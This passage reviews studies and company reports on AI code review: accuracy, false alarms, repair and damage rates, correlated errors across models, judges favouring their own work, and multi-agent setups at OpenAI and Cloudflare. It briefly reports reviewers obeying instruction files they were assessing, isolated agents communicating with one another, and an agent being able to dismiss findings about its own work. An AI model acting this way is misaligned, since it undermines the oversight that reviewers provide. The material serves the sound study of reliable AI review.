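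The table shows what reviewers chose to mention, which may be less than they could find. So Yang and colleagues gave three agents 446 of the pull requests, along with the full repositories, and checked the agents' reviews against 1,912 concerns that people had raised and the researchers had verified. Two human judges counted a concern as found only if they could quote a passage in which the agent made the same point. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code found 3.2% and Codex found 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%. None caught any of the 38 references to files, commands or practices that had never existed.

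The word "cannot" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports. Each agent ran once, using its standard review command. About a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that never engaged with the instructions, so its score partly reflects low effort. Agents also got no credit for valid points that nobody else had raised. The study doesn't show how many of the 1,912 concerns a second person would have raised, and for prose instructions that share could be small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same agents review code competently, and leave open whether the gap is a lasting limitation or a result of too little training on these files.

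Yang and colleagues also describe cases where an agent was confidently wrong. OpenCode praised the folder structure in an instruction file that referred to a directory that didn't exist. Another of their examples is doubtful. Claude Code and Codex both reported that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, after a person had confirmed that it was Java 21. Yang and colleagues call Java 25 an invention, but it has been a long-term-support version since September 2025. It was probably the latest such version when the agents ran, but not yet at the date of the pull request.

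An agent reviewing an instruction file may load the file as its own instructions, a problem that doesn't arise when reviewing code. In several cases, the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess.

### Results from daily use

Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, has published an unusually detailed account of an AI reviewer in daily use, *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The tool comments on pull requests but leaves decisions to people. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the change, its description and Atlassian's review guidelines, and proposes comments. A smaller model discards proposals that don't fit the change, and a classifier trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments then discards those that developers are unlikely to act on. In the year to mid-2025 the tool made over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 repositories.

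Developers edited the relevant lines in their next revision after 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human reviewers' comments. Both percentages come from one week in July 2025, although the study covers a year. RovoDev chooses its comments with a classifier trained to pick those that lead to edits, so the 38.7% partly measures how well the classifier does this. It doesn't show that the comments followed by edits were right or that the rest were wrong.

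Pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. They also received an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this. But completion times and the number of human comments also fell after Atlassian introduced the tool widely.

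When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran RovoDev on past pull requests, only 4% of its comments matched a person's comment in both place and meaning. This suggests that RovoDev was mostly not making the comments people would otherwise have made. The drop in human comments may instead mean that people had less to correct, or that they looked less carefully after the tool had reviewed the code.

Open-source developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered from CodeRabbit's AI reviewer, accepted 36.4% and discussed 7.3% with colleagues, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 31,073 comments in 239 repositories that had drawn a reply by September 2025. A language model classified most of the replies. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month.

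Developers judged 7,570 of the answered comments, or 24%, to be false alarms. CodeRabbit had made 332,693 comments in these repositories, most of which got no reply, so the false alarms that developers identified were 2.3% of all comments. The true rate could be well above 2.3%, because a developer who ignores a bad comment leaves no record of it, and it could be below 24%, because people may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

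Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, but unmarked findings aren't necessarily correct. It also reports that the reviewer finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25.

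OpenAI's present reviewer was developed partly from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize answers containing code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rewarded the model for critiques that contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who spent about 50 minutes on each example. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. The code samples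 were short, and CriticGPT couldn't look at other files. OpenAI later gave its reviewers access to the whole repository and let them run code. It found that a GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. In tests on problems OpenAI's engineers already knew about, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in people's code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

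High rates of use and acceptance don't show that the resulting reviews are better. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. In that analysis, some ways of using agents were associated with faster decisions, but none were associated with better review quality.

### Which faults AI reviewers find and which they miss

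AI reviewers do best when the evidence for a fault is close to the changed lines. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents passed more of the tests about unusual inputs and incorrect behavior than of those about design or documentation. People can miss even a serious fault close to the changed lines. At Anthropic, a one-line change that looked routine would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

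Serious finds like this may be the exception, though. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which people with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of review, found that models tend to report optional advice as defects when they lack evidence.

Faults that span several parts of a system are harder to find. *From Static to Dynamic* attributes 23.4% of missed defects to connections between distant pieces of code, and another 22.3% to reviewers failing to work out what the code was supposed to do. A reviewer that can't see all the relevant parts may also raise a false alarm. CodeRabbit warned that one program would keep requesting new pages forever, but the developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. Giving a reviewer access to the whole repository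 helps only if the missing information is there.

Developers' intentions often aren't written down, so an AI reviewer can mistake a compromise for a fault. CodeRabbit, for example, asked for error handling that a developer had intentionally left out of a prototype. Almost a quarter of the comments that developers rejected criticized deliberate compromises like this one. Over time, false alarms and other invalid comments made up a smaller share of the rejections, while clashes with developers' intentions and preferences made up a larger share. Project conventions cause similar problems. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a human reviewer asked for a different way of detecting whether a program was running on Google's Colab service, only because the rest of the project did it that way. AI agents passed between 7.9% and 27% of the tests about maintainability, the category that includes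 such conventions. Teams can reduce these errors by writing down their conventions and reasons where the AI reviewer will read them.

AI reviewers seldom question whether a change should exist. The direct evidence comes from instruction files, where people had objected to 98 rules or files as unwarranted and the best agents raised five of those objections. In one case, a person asked whether the project wanted AI agents to use a particular feature. An agent looking for errors would not raise that question, because the text contained none.

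## When a second model's review helps and when it harms

A false alarm does little harm if the writer recognizes and ignores it. But if the writer acts on it, or if the reviewer can edit the code directly, a working program can break. Whether a second model makes the work worse therefore depends partly on how good the drafts were.

### The break-even rule

Treat a review pass as the whole step from a draft to a revised version, whoever makes the revision. Its repair rate, α, is the probability that it turns incorrect work into correct work. Its damage rate, β, is the probability that it turns correct work into incorrect work. If a share *p* of the drafts is correct, the pass repairs α of the incorrect ones and damages β of the correct ones:

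change in the share that is correct = α(1 − *p*) − β*p*

This is positive when α(1 − *p*) is greater than β*p*, which rearranges to

*p* < α ÷ (α + β)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If the share of drafts that are already correct is above this, the pass does more harm than good.

Suppose a review pass repairs half of all incorrect drafts and damages 5% of correct ones. If 700 of 1,000 drafts are correct, it repairs 150 and damages 35. If the writer improves until 960 are correct, the same pass repairs 20 and damages 48, because fewer drafts are incorrect. The pass damages more drafts than it repairs once the writer's accuracy exceeds the break-even point of 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or about 91%.

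Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule under other names, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls the two rates recovery and harm. When 75% of drafts are correct, a review pass breaks even if its repair rate is three times its damage rate. At 95%, the repair rate must be 19 times the damage rate, so a pass that damages more than one in 19 correct drafts lowers the share of correct drafts even if it repairs every faulty one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, repeated passes move the share of correct drafts toward the level at which a pass breaks even.

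Total scores before and after a review don't show how often the reviewer repairs wrong answers or how often it damages correct ones. Reitich reworks an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 checked its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 repaired between zero and nine answers and damaged between eight and 17. Finding the two rates requires comparing each draft with its revision.

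The rates also depend on what the reviewer receives. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the model also received material that another model had produced to help, it broke 100.

### Claude and Codex review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted separately how often review repaired code and how often it damaged it. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions alone, then reviewed their own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

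| Writer | Reviewer | Problems passed | Repaired | Damaged | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.226 | 86.2 s |
| Codex | none | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.190 | 38.5 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.443 | 112.4 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.312 | 67.9 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.382 | 118.0 s |
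| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.389 | 135.8 s |

Review by either Claude or Codex improved Codex's drafts. Claude's review of its own drafts made no overall difference, while Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse, though the decline was barely statistically significant.

| Writer | Reviewer | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | Break-even accuracy | Drafts already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
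| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 93% | 71.6% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 90% | 71.6% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 71% | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91% | 91.4% |

The rule has to fit these results because its rates come from the same 116 problems, so it's more useful for explaining why Codex's review of Claude went badly. Claude's drafts were usually correct, which left little to gain, but that explains only a small part of the loss. If Codex had repaired and damaged Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own drafts, it would have repaired about six and damaged about eight. Instead, it repaired three and damaged 13. The ten problems Claude got wrong were probably harder, and Codex also broke a larger share of Claude's working drafts than of its own.

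A team can't assume that a reviewer's rates measured on one writer's drafts will hold for another's. Reitich found a similar limit with arithmetic problems. Rates from one set predicted the results on new problems of the same kind, but could mislead when the mix of easy and hard problems changed.

Xiang and colleagues think that harmful reviews tend to rewrite a draft while helpful ones repair one part of it, but they read only a selection of cases and didn't count rewrites. In one harmful review, Codex took a draft by Claude that had passed, which kept a sorted list to find the median of a moving window of numbers, and replaced the list with a different data structure. The new version failed. In a helpful one, Codex restored some values that its own draft had wrongly deleted and left the rest unchanged. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs was trivial, since it only removed formatting marks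 that had stopped the testing program from reading the solution.

Claude working alone passed two more problems than Codex with Claude's review, at about half the cost and in less time. A team that can choose which model writes would do better to use Claude without a review. If Codex has to write, reviewing its own work adds 15 passed problems for $0.12 and 29 seconds per problem, while a review by Claude adds 21 for $0.25 and 74 seconds.

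These results come from one benchmark of short, self-contained programs, with one review pass and two models that now have successors. Codex had only ten incorrect Claude drafts to repair, so its true repair rate on them could be from about 7% to 65%. Even at 65%, with the same damage rate, the break-even accuracy would be 84%, below Claude's 91.4%.

A bigger limitation of the result is that the reviewers could rewrite the work, whereas the writer of an ordinary pull request can reject a reviewer's finding. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene, which might prevent some needless rewrites.

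How often reviewers object to correct work therefore matters a lot. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed hardware designs. They rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. A writer model that revised its design after every rejection would be alerted to nearly every bug, but would also rework many correct designs.

### Why several reviewers can miss the same fault

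A team that worries about missed faults might add more reviewers. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of faults, two together miss 9% and five together miss 0.24% (0.3⁵). But some faults may be invisible to all of them, perhaps because they all misread the specification in the same way. If 10% of faults are invisible and each reviewer still misses 30% in total, each misses about 22% of the visible faults.

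| Reviewers | Faults that all miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all miss, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

After the third reviewer, almost everything that still gets through is invisible to all of them, and adding more makes little difference.

The extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If five independent reviewers each flag 10% of sound changes, together they flag 41%. Requiring at least three of the five to agree would cut the false alarm rate to about 1%, but the panel would then miss 16% of faults instead of 0.24%, even with fully independent reviewers.

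Engineers encountered the problem of shared errors long before they had AI reviewers. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-defense system. The programmers worked separately, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

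Monperrus's case for leaving review to agents depends on different agents missing different faults. He has since helped test a related assumption, that programs written by coding agents fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

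Many of the faulty programs shared one geometric mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. A reviewer who made the same mistake wouldn't catch it.

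Voting still helped, because it removed most of the failures that only one program had. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on an average of 131. But such a group fails whenever two of its members fail on the same input, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

### How alike models' errors are

Models from different companies share more mistakes than chance would explain, and the overlap is greater among more capable models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It adjusted for how often two accurate models would agree anyway, and compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers.

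*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options.

More recent models are no exception. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. For *n* judges with an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply as much information:

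effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number for these three judges is 1.4. Adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. A panel of ten judges built from smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an effective number of about 2.2. These numbers describe how much evidence a panel's agreement provides but don't predict how often its majority will be right.

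Actual votes have also produced modest results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. In *RTLReviewBench*, a vote of three models from different providers only matched the best model. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried many ways of combining four code reviewers' verdicts, and the combination that did best on separate data tied with the best single reviewer.

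Voting may be the wrong way to combine reviewers, though. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, but a vote can't pick out the right answer when most models are wrong. In code review, someone can often check a finding by running the code, so a lone reviewer can show that a fault is real. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a collection of review comments that people confirmed as valid, supports pooling findings this way. Many of the comments came from only one model, and three models had all found just 11 of them.

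Low overlap doesn't prove that models have different blind spots, however, because the same model finds different things each time it runs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52% of the findings that either one made, while reviews by different models shared 41% on average. So running one model twice would have produced most of the variety seen between two models.

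### Whether models go easy on their own work

Most of this evidence concerns two models judging the same item. A model reviewing its own draft may miss a fault because of the same mistake that produced it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems, from Sudoku to science questions, and check solutions to them. They asked how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until a checker accepted one. Models gained least from checking themselves, more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or from models in its family.

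Some models may gain little from a separate review because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of the solutions from two older model families. Xiang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts. Claude took more than twice as long as Codex to write a solution, perhaps because it was checking more as it wrote.

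A checker that accepts its own errors might be lenient toward all errors rather than favoring its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the analysis found that each model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others.

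Other studies suggest that judges favor their own answers less than early reports implied. A judge that can't answer a question will be unreliable at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them, and this can look like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's, and only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

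For code, *Style, Not Self* (2026) found one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Haiku's 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the gap came from a preference for code with documentation, which Haiku's solutions had and DeepSeek's mostly lacked. After the researchers removed these style differences, the self-preference was no longer significant.

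Choosing between two working programs is a different task from finding a fault in a program. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so self-review can be worthwhile when a model's first drafts have many faults.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not remove all favoritism. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct more often than those of a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate.

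### A fresh session, a new prompt or a different model

The easiest way to make a reviewer more independent is to start a new session, so that the model sees the finished work without the conversation that led to it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for real software problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. In a fresh session, 99% of the time, a patch that passed its tests got a higher rating than one that failed them. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. Telling a model in a fresh session that it had written the code made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the conversation.

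Song's results are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and in separate sessions it planted five errors in each. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 27.1% for reviews in the original session. The gap could easily be due to chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had used the same material to argue for fresh sessions. The later study dropped one original-session run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and Song couldn't confirm that a model had written them.

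A fresh session is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and removes a bias that Khullar and colleagues measured directly. But the model's knowledge and tendencies stay the same, so a fresh session can't reveal faults that the model would miss in any session.

Rewording the prompt seems to do even less. Hossain and colleagues asked some judges to compare two responses directly and others to score each response first. On their main dataset, judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same one. A prompt can do more if it changes what the reviewer looks at. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can catch its own errors when it focuses on one claim, looks up a source, repeats a calculation, or sees several attempts that disagree. In the login example, a reviewer told to list every order in which two events can happen might find a collision that it would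 miss if asked only to look for bugs.

A different model has been trained differently, and the results from Lu and colleagues favor using one as the reviewer. But they mostly compared older model families that differed considerably in ability. Among the strongest recent models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The fact that a reviewer comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that its errors are independent.

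In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Claude alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 alone found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 rather than 85, which suggests that they tended to miss the same errors.

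The benefit also varied with the material. Every review by a different model scored higher on the tutorials than any review by Claude, but Claude in a fresh session did best on code. These results are tentative, because a program matched findings to errors and nobody checked the matches by hand, and because Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors.

The most independent reviewer may also be a poor one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and much smaller ones, but the smaller ones were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six strong models produced a majority answer that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests checkers on difficult mathematics, and in it Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in answers from two stronger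 models. A weaker reviewer that can rewrite the work can also make it worse, as Codex did with Claude's drafts. A reviewer from another model family is most promising when it is about as capable as the writer.

Even separate sessions may not be independent in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. A team therefore has to verify that its sessions are independent.

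A team can measure how much a second reviewer adds by planting faults. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 planted faults. If their misses are independent, about four faults will get past both, so the second reviewer will catch about 16 of the 20 that the first missed. If 12 get past both, the second adds only eight, either because the reviewers share blind spots or because some faults are hard for any reviewer to catch. To estimate α and β as well, the team can let the writer act on the reviews, then count how many planted faults the revisions remove and how many sound changes they break.

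## How agents are organised to review one another

Codex could break Claude's working programs only because it had permission to rewrite them. Anyone who sets up AI review has to decide which agents get that permission, what each agent can see, and who makes the final decision to accept or reject a change.

### One writer and one reviewer

In the simplest arrangement, one agent writes a change and another reviews it in a separate session. Anthropic's Claude Code has a built-in command that starts a second agent, which reads the changes on the developer's branch and sends a list of findings to the first agent's session. The first agent makes the repairs, and the developer decides whether the work is finished. The command can also apply the findings immediately, which saves a step but removes the chance to reject a false alarm first.

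A single reviewer may make very little difference. In Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone solved 77% of 105 programming-contest problems. It still solved 77% when a second session reviewed each program and the first revised it once, and 75% with two independent reviewers. Qiu and Gill suggest that a lone reviewer may approve everything without checking, or list minor points and miss the real fault. On problems from the same collection, Xiang and colleagues saw much larger gains from reviews of Codex's drafts, so the result varies with the models.

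### OpenAI's experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months of a software product that a team at OpenAI began in an empty repository in late August 2025, with a rule that people would write no code by hand. Codex wrote the code, the tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instructions for working in the repository. The product grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. They averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and some outside testers used the product.

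For each task, an engineer wrote a description and started an agent. The agent made the change, reviewed it, and asked other agents to review it too. It then answered their comments, revised the code, and repeated the process until every agent reviewer was satisfied. (Such a loop needs a stopping rule in case a reviewer is never satisfied.) People could review a pull request but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own work.

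The engineers didn't read everything, and the volume of code explains why. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At the speed of Fagan's inspections, one pull request would take almost four and a half hours to read, and each engineer would have needed nearly 16 hours a day just to read.

An agent can't see a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head, so the engineers moved these decisions into the repository. They first tried a single long instruction file, but it took up room the agent needed for the task, went out of date, and made everything seem equally important. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, specifications and plans. Automated checks confirm that these documents are up to date and linked to one another. Another agent regularly looks for documents that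 no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

The team also enforced rules with linters, which are programs that check code without running it. The team divided the product's code into layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface, and the linters reject any code that depends on a layer it shouldn't. Other rules limit file size and standardize names. The error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. When a review comment or a user's bug report exposed a weakness, the engineers updated the documentation or added a rule. They also let each agent start its own copy of the product, operate it in a browser and read its logs, so that the agent could reproduce a bug and confirm that a fix worked.

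Few checks could block a merge. When a test failed only some of the time, agents often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that fixing mistakes took little effort and delays did more harm, though he says this approach would be irresponsible on a team with low output. Even so, the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

Lopopolo warns that the agents' ability to carry a feature from start to finish depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment. He also doesn't know whether the design of a product written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. The experiment shows that a small team can work this way on an internal product, but not how many faults the agent reviewers caught or how much of the result came from them rather than the linters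 and tests.

### Specialists and a coordinator

Cloudflare first tried reviewing code with one broad prompt, which produced mostly noise. Now up to seven specialist agents examine a pull request at the same time. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and whether the repository's instructions for agents are still accurate. Each agent works in its own session, where it can search the code, and reads only the parts of the change that concern its subject.

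Cloudflare found that the most valuable part of a specialist reviewer's prompt is the list of things to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must not report risks that depend on unlikely conditions, or problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Each finding is rated as critical (an attacker could exploit it, or it would cause an outage), a warning (a concrete risk) or a suggestion (a possible improvement).

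The specialists send their findings to a coordinator, which runs on a stronger model. It removes duplicates, moves findings to the right category, and drops those it considers speculative or wrong, reading the code when it isn't sure. It then decides whether to approve the change, following written rules that favor approval. A single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change, but a critical finding does. A person can override the decision by writing "break glass" in a comment.

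The number of agents depends on the size of the change and on the names of the files it touches.

| Level of review | Changes it covers | Agents | Reviews in a month | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Larger changes, and any that touch security-related files | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

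If every review had cost as much as a full one, the month's bill would have been about 40% higher. The review levels probably account for only part of that difference, because small changes are cheaper to review however many agents are used.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. Most pull requests had more than one review because the system runs again when the developer submits a new version. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19 per review, or a little over $3 per pull request. Reviews averaged about 1.2 findings. Cloudflare's figures show that 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical, compared with 4% of the security reviewer's, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share.

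People used "break glass" 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. Developers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix", so they may have disagreed with the agents more often than this. None of these figures measures how many faults the agents missed. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, and that the agents struggle with architecture, effects on other systems, and faults that depend on timing.

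### One security fault, step by step

An invented example shows how Cloudflare's rules would handle a hidden fault. An agent adds a page where customers can download their invoices. The code checks that the customer is logged in, then fetches the invoice whose number appears in the web address, without checking whose it is. The tests pass because each test customer downloads only their own invoices.

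The writer opens a pull request with the message "Customers can now download past invoices. All tests pass." The system removes generated files from the diff and strips the message of any markup that could disguise instructions to the reviewers. It counts 180 changed lines and orders a full review. The coordinator starts the specialists, including a security reviewer whose instructions include "Report only what is exploitable or concretely dangerous." Two specialists find problems with the code, and a third finds problems with the documentation.

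| Specialist | Severity | Message to the coordinator | Coordinator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Critical | "Line 48 checks the login, but nothing checks that the invoice belongs to this customer. Changing the number in the address opens other people's invoices." | Keep |
| Code quality | Warning | "Line 52 looks up the invoice by number alone. Other lookups in this file also use the account." | Merge with the security finding |
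| Code quality | Warning | "Nothing handles an invoice number that doesn't exist." | Drop, because line 55 handles it |
| Documentation | Suggestion | "The customer guide doesn't mention this page." | Keep |

The coordinator blocks the change and posts one comment: "Critical: any logged-in customer can open any invoice, because the lookup on line 52 doesn't check the account. Suggestion: add the page to the customer guide." The writer corrects the lookup, adds a test in which one customer requests another's invoice, and submits the new version with the message "Lookup now requires a matching account." In the second review, the coordinator compares the code with its earlier comment, closes the critical finding, and approves the change with the suggestion still open.

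The fault could easily have gone through if the change had been 80 lines long, in files whose names didn't suggest security. The system would then have run a lite review, and Cloudflare lists the security reviewer only among the agents in a full review. The code quality reviewer might still have sent its warning about line 52, but a single warning isn't enough to block a change.

The "won't fix" rule is also risky when the writer is an agent, because the agent could use it to dismiss findings about its own work. A team that adopts the rule should accept a "won't fix" reply only from people.

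### Merging duplicate findings

In the example, the coordinator had to recognize that findings about lines 48 and 52 described the same fault. Comparing line numbers isn't enough to determine this. If the code quality reviewer had instead reported that line 52 crashes when the invoice number contains a letter, the two findings would have described separate faults in the same lookup. A coordinator that merged the findings would probably have lost one of the faults, and the writer would have repaired only the other.

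A duplicate in the list takes up a little of the writer's time, but merging two different faults can let one into the product. So when it's unclear whether two findings describe the same fault, the coordinator should keep both. When it merges findings, it should keep the highest severity. If it had merged the invoice findings under the code quality reviewer's "warning", the change could have been accepted with the fault still in it.

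Cloudflare's total for the month may also count some faults several times. When a fault is still there in the next version, the coordinator has to report it again to keep its comment open.

### Reviewers who try to refute findings

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have one agent challenge another's findings. In Qiu and Gill's arrangement, the writer submits a program and can't edit it during the review. A reviewer reports faults, and a critic in a fresh session reads both the program and the review and objects to anything that seems wrong. The reviewer answers, and they continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds. The writer then revises the program, and the process starts again. The program passes when the reviewer and the critic agree immediately that it has no faults.

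With this arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87% of the contest problems, compared with 77% when it worked alone. Another method, which used three separate reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their reports, solved 82%, or about five fewer problems. The critic may not account for all of the improvement over a single reviewer, because the writer could revise its program repeatedly here but only once in the single-reviewer test.

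The critic could also make reviews worse. Qiu and Gill had the agents review 100 real pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The reviewer and critic together had an F1 score of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real fault. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic dropped its objection. Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that the reviewer had to answer each objection with code that confirmed or refuted the fault. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. Because they found the problem and tested the solution on the same pull requests, the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

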